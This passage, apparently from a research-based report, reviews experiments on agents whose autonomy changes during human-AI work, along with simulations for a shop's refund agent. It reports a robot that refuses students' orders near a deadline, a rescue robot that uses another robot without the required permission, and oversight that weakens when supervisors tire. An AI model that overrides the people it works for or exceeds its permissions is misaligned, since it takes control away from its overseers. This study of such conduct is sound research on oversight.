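*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) made similar checks in a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments. It varied the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected, from 60% to 100%. As this share rose, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target rose from 17 to 21 when reviewers looked only at cases the AI had flagged, and from 24 to 27 when they also carried out ordinary reviews. The combined method did better throughout, so we can draw that conclusion without knowing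 exactly how good the reviewers are. But changing one number at a time can miss the effects of combinations, so the shop should also simulate a tired supervisor together with a poor risk score.

More runs reduce random variation but don't correct a wrong assumption. A thousand simulated days are enough to estimate the daily number of wrong refunds to within about 0.1. Every rule should be tested on the same simulated days, so that an unlucky batch of complaints doesn't make one rule look worse than another.

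A simulation that tests a rule for changing the agent's autonomy must include events that the rule should respond to. For example, a faulty batch of kettles could raise the agent's error rate from 10% to 40% for an afternoon, and the rule could lower the threshold for review after four overrides in the last 20 refunds. The test should also include ordinary days, because the rule will sometimes react to a chance cluster of errors and create unnecessary work.

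The fairest comparison is with the best fixed threshold, which the researcher should choose using a separate set of days. Beating a rule that reviews everything would prove little, since the fixed threshold of 0.5 already beats that rule by about €200 a day.

If a rule raises the agent's autonomy whenever overrides become rare, the simulation can also show how often the rule raises autonomy only because a tired supervisor is overriding less, and whether planting errors for the supervisor to catch would prevent this.

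## What happened when autonomy changed during simulated tasks

A person supervising an agent may not notice a change in its autonomy, or may dislike the change. Several experiments have therefore changed an agent's autonomy while real people worked with it on simulated tasks.

### An office agent with changing autonomy

In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a computer game set in an office. Each person spent three eight-minute rounds unpacking boxes of documents and books with an agent. They had to cooperate because only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could fetch their labels. They earned five points for each completed folder or book on the shelf and one for each piece of trash in the bin. New boxes arrived only if one of them answered the doorbell in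 time, and the person often couldn't see it ringing.

The agent sometimes ran into a problem or noticed something more important to do. Its level of autonomy determined what happened next:

- With no autonomy, it stood idle or carried on with its current job.
- With low autonomy, it asked the person what to do.
- With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for confirmation.
- With high autonomy, it acted and told the person.

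Four groups of ten people each had an agent fixed at one of these levels. The fifth group had an adaptive agent that moved between them. The researchers based its rules on five criteria:

1. How confident is the agent that it can do the job correctly?
2. How much harm would a failure do?
3. What does the agent think the person is doing, planning and able to see?
4. Which of them would do the job better?
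5. Would the change require the person to do something different?

They took these criteria from earlier research and from a pilot study with fixed levels of autonomy. In the pilot, people liked it when the agent brought the right label without asking, but an agent that kept offering blue labels to someone handling green documents was confusing. The resulting rules included these:

| Situation | Level | What the agent does |
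|---|---|---|
| The person needs a label, but the agent is unsure which colour | Low | Asks what to do |
| The person needs a label, and the agent is confident about the colour | High | Brings it |
| The doorbell rings and the person can't answer it | High | Accepts the delivery |
| The person gives an order that seems inefficient | Moderate | Suggests an alternative |
| The agent runs out of books to sort | None | Waits |

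The person could give the agent an order at any time. The agent could question an order once, but it then obeyed unless the person accepted its alternative. Even the most autonomous version therefore left the final decision to the person.

| Agent's autonomy | Average score (standard deviation) | Average number of orders from the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 (34.6) | 30 |
| Low | 197.4 (30.9) | 31 |
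| Moderate | 203.3 (30.6) | 19 |
| High | 210.9 (36.8) | 16 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 (36.0) | 17.5 |

Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They averaged about nine points more than teams with the high-autonomy agent, which is less than the value of two books. Salikutluk and colleagues had ten people per group, but a study would need about 250 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small if scores varied this much.

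Deliveries did differ significantly between groups. Teams with the adaptive or high-autonomy agent accepted more boxes than the other three groups. But both of these agents could answer the doorbell without asking, so the likely cause is high autonomy for that one job rather than the ability to change levels. The experiment had no agent with a fixed level for each job, such as one that always answered the door and always asked about labels. It therefore can't show whether an agent needs to change its autonomy during the work or whether a designer could choose suitable levels in advance.

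The result is also limited as evidence about other workplaces, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand for this office after watching people play a very similar game. A shop would need its own rules, and bad ones could easily make an adaptive agent perform worse than a fixed one.

Mistakes in the game also did little harm. When the high-autonomy agent brought the wrong label, most people gave it a new order or found a document that matched the label. The researchers think the task may have been too easy to show large effects, because people could do well even when they had to direct the agent by hand. An agent's ability to lower its own autonomy would probably matter more in tasks where mistakes do more harm, such as making bank transfers.

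### A robot that stopped taking orders near the deadline

*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) tested a robot that could refuse an order. Ten students played explorers on another planet. They had to find boxes, solve the multiplication problems inside and send the results to a spacecraft through a simulated robot, which first had to find a place with a good signal. Each run lasted four minutes and failed if the team hadn't sent its results by then.

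Every student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could act on its own judgement. The second robot ranked its goals by multiplying each one's importance by its urgency. The urgency of obeying orders stayed the same, while finding a signal and sending the data became more urgent as time ran out. The robot started looking for a signal after 150 seconds if it didn't already have one, and started the transmission after 195 seconds if nobody else had. It announced what it was doing, and if an order conflicted with its plan, it apologised and explained why it couldn't comply.

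Students sent their data in an average of 2.6 of the three runs with the more autonomous robot, compared with 0.8 with the obedient one. Both robots announced the remaining time every 30 seconds, so reminders alone weren't enough. Students also gave fewer orders with the more autonomous robot, an average of 54 compared with 80.

The effect on the students' own work was less clear. They completed an average of 6.4 problems with either robot, but got 4.5 right with the autonomous robot and 3.5 with the obedient one. Schermerhorn and Scheutz call this difference marginally significant (p = 0.08). That p-value matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.17, so this is weak evidence that the autonomous robot freed up the students' attention.

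The students rated the autonomous robot as more helpful and more capable. However, the researchers had designed the task so that taking over near the deadline was nearly always right. They planned a later experiment with a robot whose independent decisions harmed the team, which would be a better test of whether people accept being overruled. A shop supervisor might be glad if the agent sent a customer's replacement kettle just before the last collection, but not if it refused to stop a mistaken transfer.

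### Ten minutes of manual control

A change in autonomy can also be meant to help the person stay alert. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether people supervise a task better after briefly doing it by hand. Participants in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated system that monitored the engine gauges.

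The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, the researchers handed the engine task back to everyone in one group for ten minutes. In another group, they did this only for people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

During the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected failures poorly. After the manual period, both groups that could receive the task detected significantly more failures than before. This supports Bainbridge's view that operators need some practice at the work they supervise, and suggests that the practice can be brief. It also suggests that a shop could reserve practice for supervisors who need it, such as those who miss planted errors.

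The improvement might come from renewed attention, a better understanding of the gauges or a break from watching. The sessions after the manual period lasted only about 40 minutes in total, so it is unclear whether ten minutes of practice would help for a day or a month.

People may also watch automation more carefully if its reliability varies. In the second experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 people supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. For half of them, the system always caught the same share of faults, either 56% or 87.5%. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

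People whose system varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. This suggests that people stopped checking because the system was predictable, not because it rarely failed. Making an agent less reliable on purpose would be a bad idea, but a shop might get a similar effect by varying the number of planted errors from week to week.

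### A robot that gave up authority to regain trust

In the office experiment, the agent lowered its autonomy when it was unsure. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) tested whether lowering autonomy could also repair trust after an agent had overstepped. Thirty people each led two robots in a simulated search-and-rescue task. RescueBot explored on its own, and HelperBot followed the person's orders. RescueBot was supposed to ask before using HelperBot.

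About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot took HelperBot without asking, then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it kept working at the same high level of autonomy. For the other half, it switched to recommending actions and waiting for a decision, and participants got a button that could forbid it from using HelperBot at all.

| Average trust score | Before RescueBot overstepped | Just after | At the end |
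|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and lower autonomy | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust continued to fall in both groups. It fell by 6.6 points after RescueBot lowered its autonomy and by 1.4 points in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results are compatible with an effect on trust anywhere from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 4, so the experiment doesn't settle whether giving up authority helps.

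Technical problems may also explain some of the decline. The simulation slowed down as it ran, from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and participants complained that the robots were slow. No group worked with a RescueBot that behaved properly throughout, so Kroon couldn't separate the effect of overstepping from that of a frustrating half-hour.

Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it. The counts of button presses imply that five of the nine had lifted the ban by the end. Evidently, people can want the power to restrict an agent without wanting the restriction to be permanent. Kroon suggests that the button may also have reminded people of what RescueBot had done. A shop might do better to reduce its agent's authority quietly and then show the supervisor a record of good decisions, but this experiment didn't test that.

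### Experiments with language-model agents

Many newer tests compare levels of autonomy without changing them during the task. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, the prompt sets one of five levels for the whole run. The level is only an instruction, so the model may not follow it. Some experiments do let control move back and forth while an agent works.

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 450 people an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. One version needed approval for every message, and another sent every message without asking. A third asked for approval only when a separate model detected sensitive information.

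People with the third version reported less concern about privacy and more trust than those who had to approve everything. They also felt more in control and were better at spotting private information in the agent's messages. Fewer requests may have made it easier to pay attention to the important ones. The comparison favours requiring approval only for high-risk actions. But this approach depends on the detector, because the agent sends any private information the detector misses. The study took participants about 15 minutes, so it couldn't show whether they would start approving the warnings out of habit.

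The person can also decide when to hand over control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor suggested trades, a Coach commented on the person's own proposals, and a Delegate made the trades itself. On every turn, participants chose whether to use the help or act alone.

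Players liked the Advisor best (44%) and the Delegate much less (19%), but groups made significantly larger combined gains only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI's proposals were better on average than people's in all three games, but people with an Advisor or Coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals. Players who weren't using a Delegate also gained when they traded with someone who was.

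This resembles the bail study, where most judges' overrides made decisions worse. But the game gave every chip a fixed value to each player, so people probably had little knowledge that the AI lacked, and the result doesn't show that people should delegate more in general. Zhu and colleagues suggest delegation with a veto window as a compromise, but they didn't test it.

An agent can also ask for help whenever it gets stuck. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent in a crafting game that turns to a person after a set number of failures. When the agent had to make a stone pickaxe, raising that number from one to three cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%. In tasks with many stages, though, waiting too long made the agent more likely to reach a state it couldn't get out of alone. The number of failures is a crude trigger because one failed attempt may do no harm while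 another uses up materials the agent can't replace. For example, a shop's agent could retry a failed search several times but should ask a person after one failed payment.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks with different amounts of human participation. At the highest level, the user supplied useful information at a fixed point without waiting to be asked. This improved the average result but made some tasks go worse, because the information came too early, repeated what the agent already had or distracted it. A person who watched the agent and chose when to step in might have done less harm than this scripted input.

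### Who triggered the change

These experiments used different triggers. In the flight simulator, a timetable or poor monitoring triggered the return to manual control. In the office, the trigger was the agent's view of the situation, and in the planet mission it was the approaching deadline. In the trading game, the person chose. Because the tasks also differed, comparing their results can't show which trigger is best.

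The flight simulator is an exception because it included two triggers in the same task. Detection improved whether everyone received the engine task or only those who were monitoring it badly. If that holds elsewhere, a shop could avoid interrupting supervisors who are already doing well. None of these experiments compared a change made by the person with the same change made by the agent.

Pochampally and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, and sometimes resisted when the system started it. The group-chat experiment complicates this finding, because people felt more in control when software chose which messages to show them than when they approved every message. The direction of the change may matter, since software that hands a decision back leaves the person more to decide than software that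 takes one over.

People may accept an agent taking over when it clearly helps them, as the students did near the deadline. But the office players disliked being told to change their own work, even when the suggestion made sense. One player, for example, was already on the way to the door when the agent asked them to answer it. People may mind an agent acting independently less than they mind it trying to direct them.

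### Whether people noticed

A person who doesn't notice that an agent's autonomy has risen may keep waiting for a request that the agent won't make. Participants in most of these experiments weren't directly asked whether they had noticed a change. In Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment, only about half of the participants could tell a more autonomous robot from a less autonomous one, and the robots' levels of autonomy didn't change.

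The students on the planet mission noticed that one robot made more of its own decisions, rating it 7.8 out of 9 on this and the other 3.8. Yet they rated the two about equally disobedient, at 4.6 and 4.7, although nine of the ten had given an order that the autonomous robot refused. Schermerhorn and Scheutz take this as a sign that the students ignored or accepted the refusals. But the obedient robot never refused an order, so its score of 4.7 is hard to explain. The students may have been rating their frustration with a robot that had failed to get the data out. These answers are therefore poor evidence that people accept disobedience.

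In the office, people rated the adaptive agent as more intelligent than the fixed ones but less autonomous than the high-autonomy one. Only the difference in rated intelligence between the adaptive agent and the agent with no autonomy was statistically significant. The ratings fit the adaptive agent's overall behavior, but they don't show that people could tell which level of autonomy it was using at a given moment.

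In the rescue mission, at least one person seems not to have noticed RescueBot overstepping, since they wrote afterwards that the robots had followed their decisions entirely. If others missed it too, RescueBot was apologising to them for something they hadn't seen.

Even a change that works as intended can confuse people. Pochampally and colleagues compare their students' surprise at OpenClaw's actions with Sarter and Woods's finding that correct but unexpected actions by cockpit automation sometimes surprised pilots. The planet robot's short announcements are an easy way to reduce this problem. The shop's agent could similarly tell the supervisor "I now send credits under €20 without asking" when the rule changes, and keep the current limits visible on her screen.

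### What switching cost

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) is the most direct test of whether switching between manual and automated control harms performance. Twenty-four people who weren't pilots did three flight tasks: steering, watching gauges and managing fuel. In each of four sessions, they worked by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. The researchers checked whether people performed better while one task was automated and worse when they took it back.

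Automating one task generally helped people do the others, especially in the early sessions. The benefit faded as people got better at doing everything by hand. The researchers found no significant ill effect when people returned to manual control, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. The companion report shows that only six people had each task automated, and a control group of six had none.

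The switches also came at regular intervals, so people could prepare for them. The experiment didn't measure how long someone needs to catch up after an unexpected handover.

Lowering an agent's autonomy can also create more messages than a person can handle. The low-autonomy office agent sent 2,181 messages over 30 rounds, or about one every seven seconds, and people responded to 27% of them. Many said they were too busy with their own work to notice the messages, and some were reluctant to move from the keyboard to the mouse to reply. The adaptive agent sent 622 messages, less than a third as many, and people accepted 42% of its suggestions. They accepted 66% of the moderate agent's suggestions, so fewer messages didn't automatically mean more useful ones.

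In the rescue mission, an unanswered question could stop the work. Some participants missed RescueBot's requests in the chat or pressed the button for removing an obstacle when they meant to rescue someone. The robot then kept waiting, and participants thought it had gone silent. Kroon found these misunderstandings only by checking the logs after participants complained. A shop that lowers its agent's autonomy during a busy afternoon could have the same problem, with customers waiting because the supervisor never saw a request. Showing the supervisor how many decisions are waiting and letting someone else answer after a few minutes would help.

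None of these experiments measured how much performance dropped after a switch that followed a long period of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that skill loss was more likely when a task stayed automated for long periods, but they tested only ten-minute blocks.
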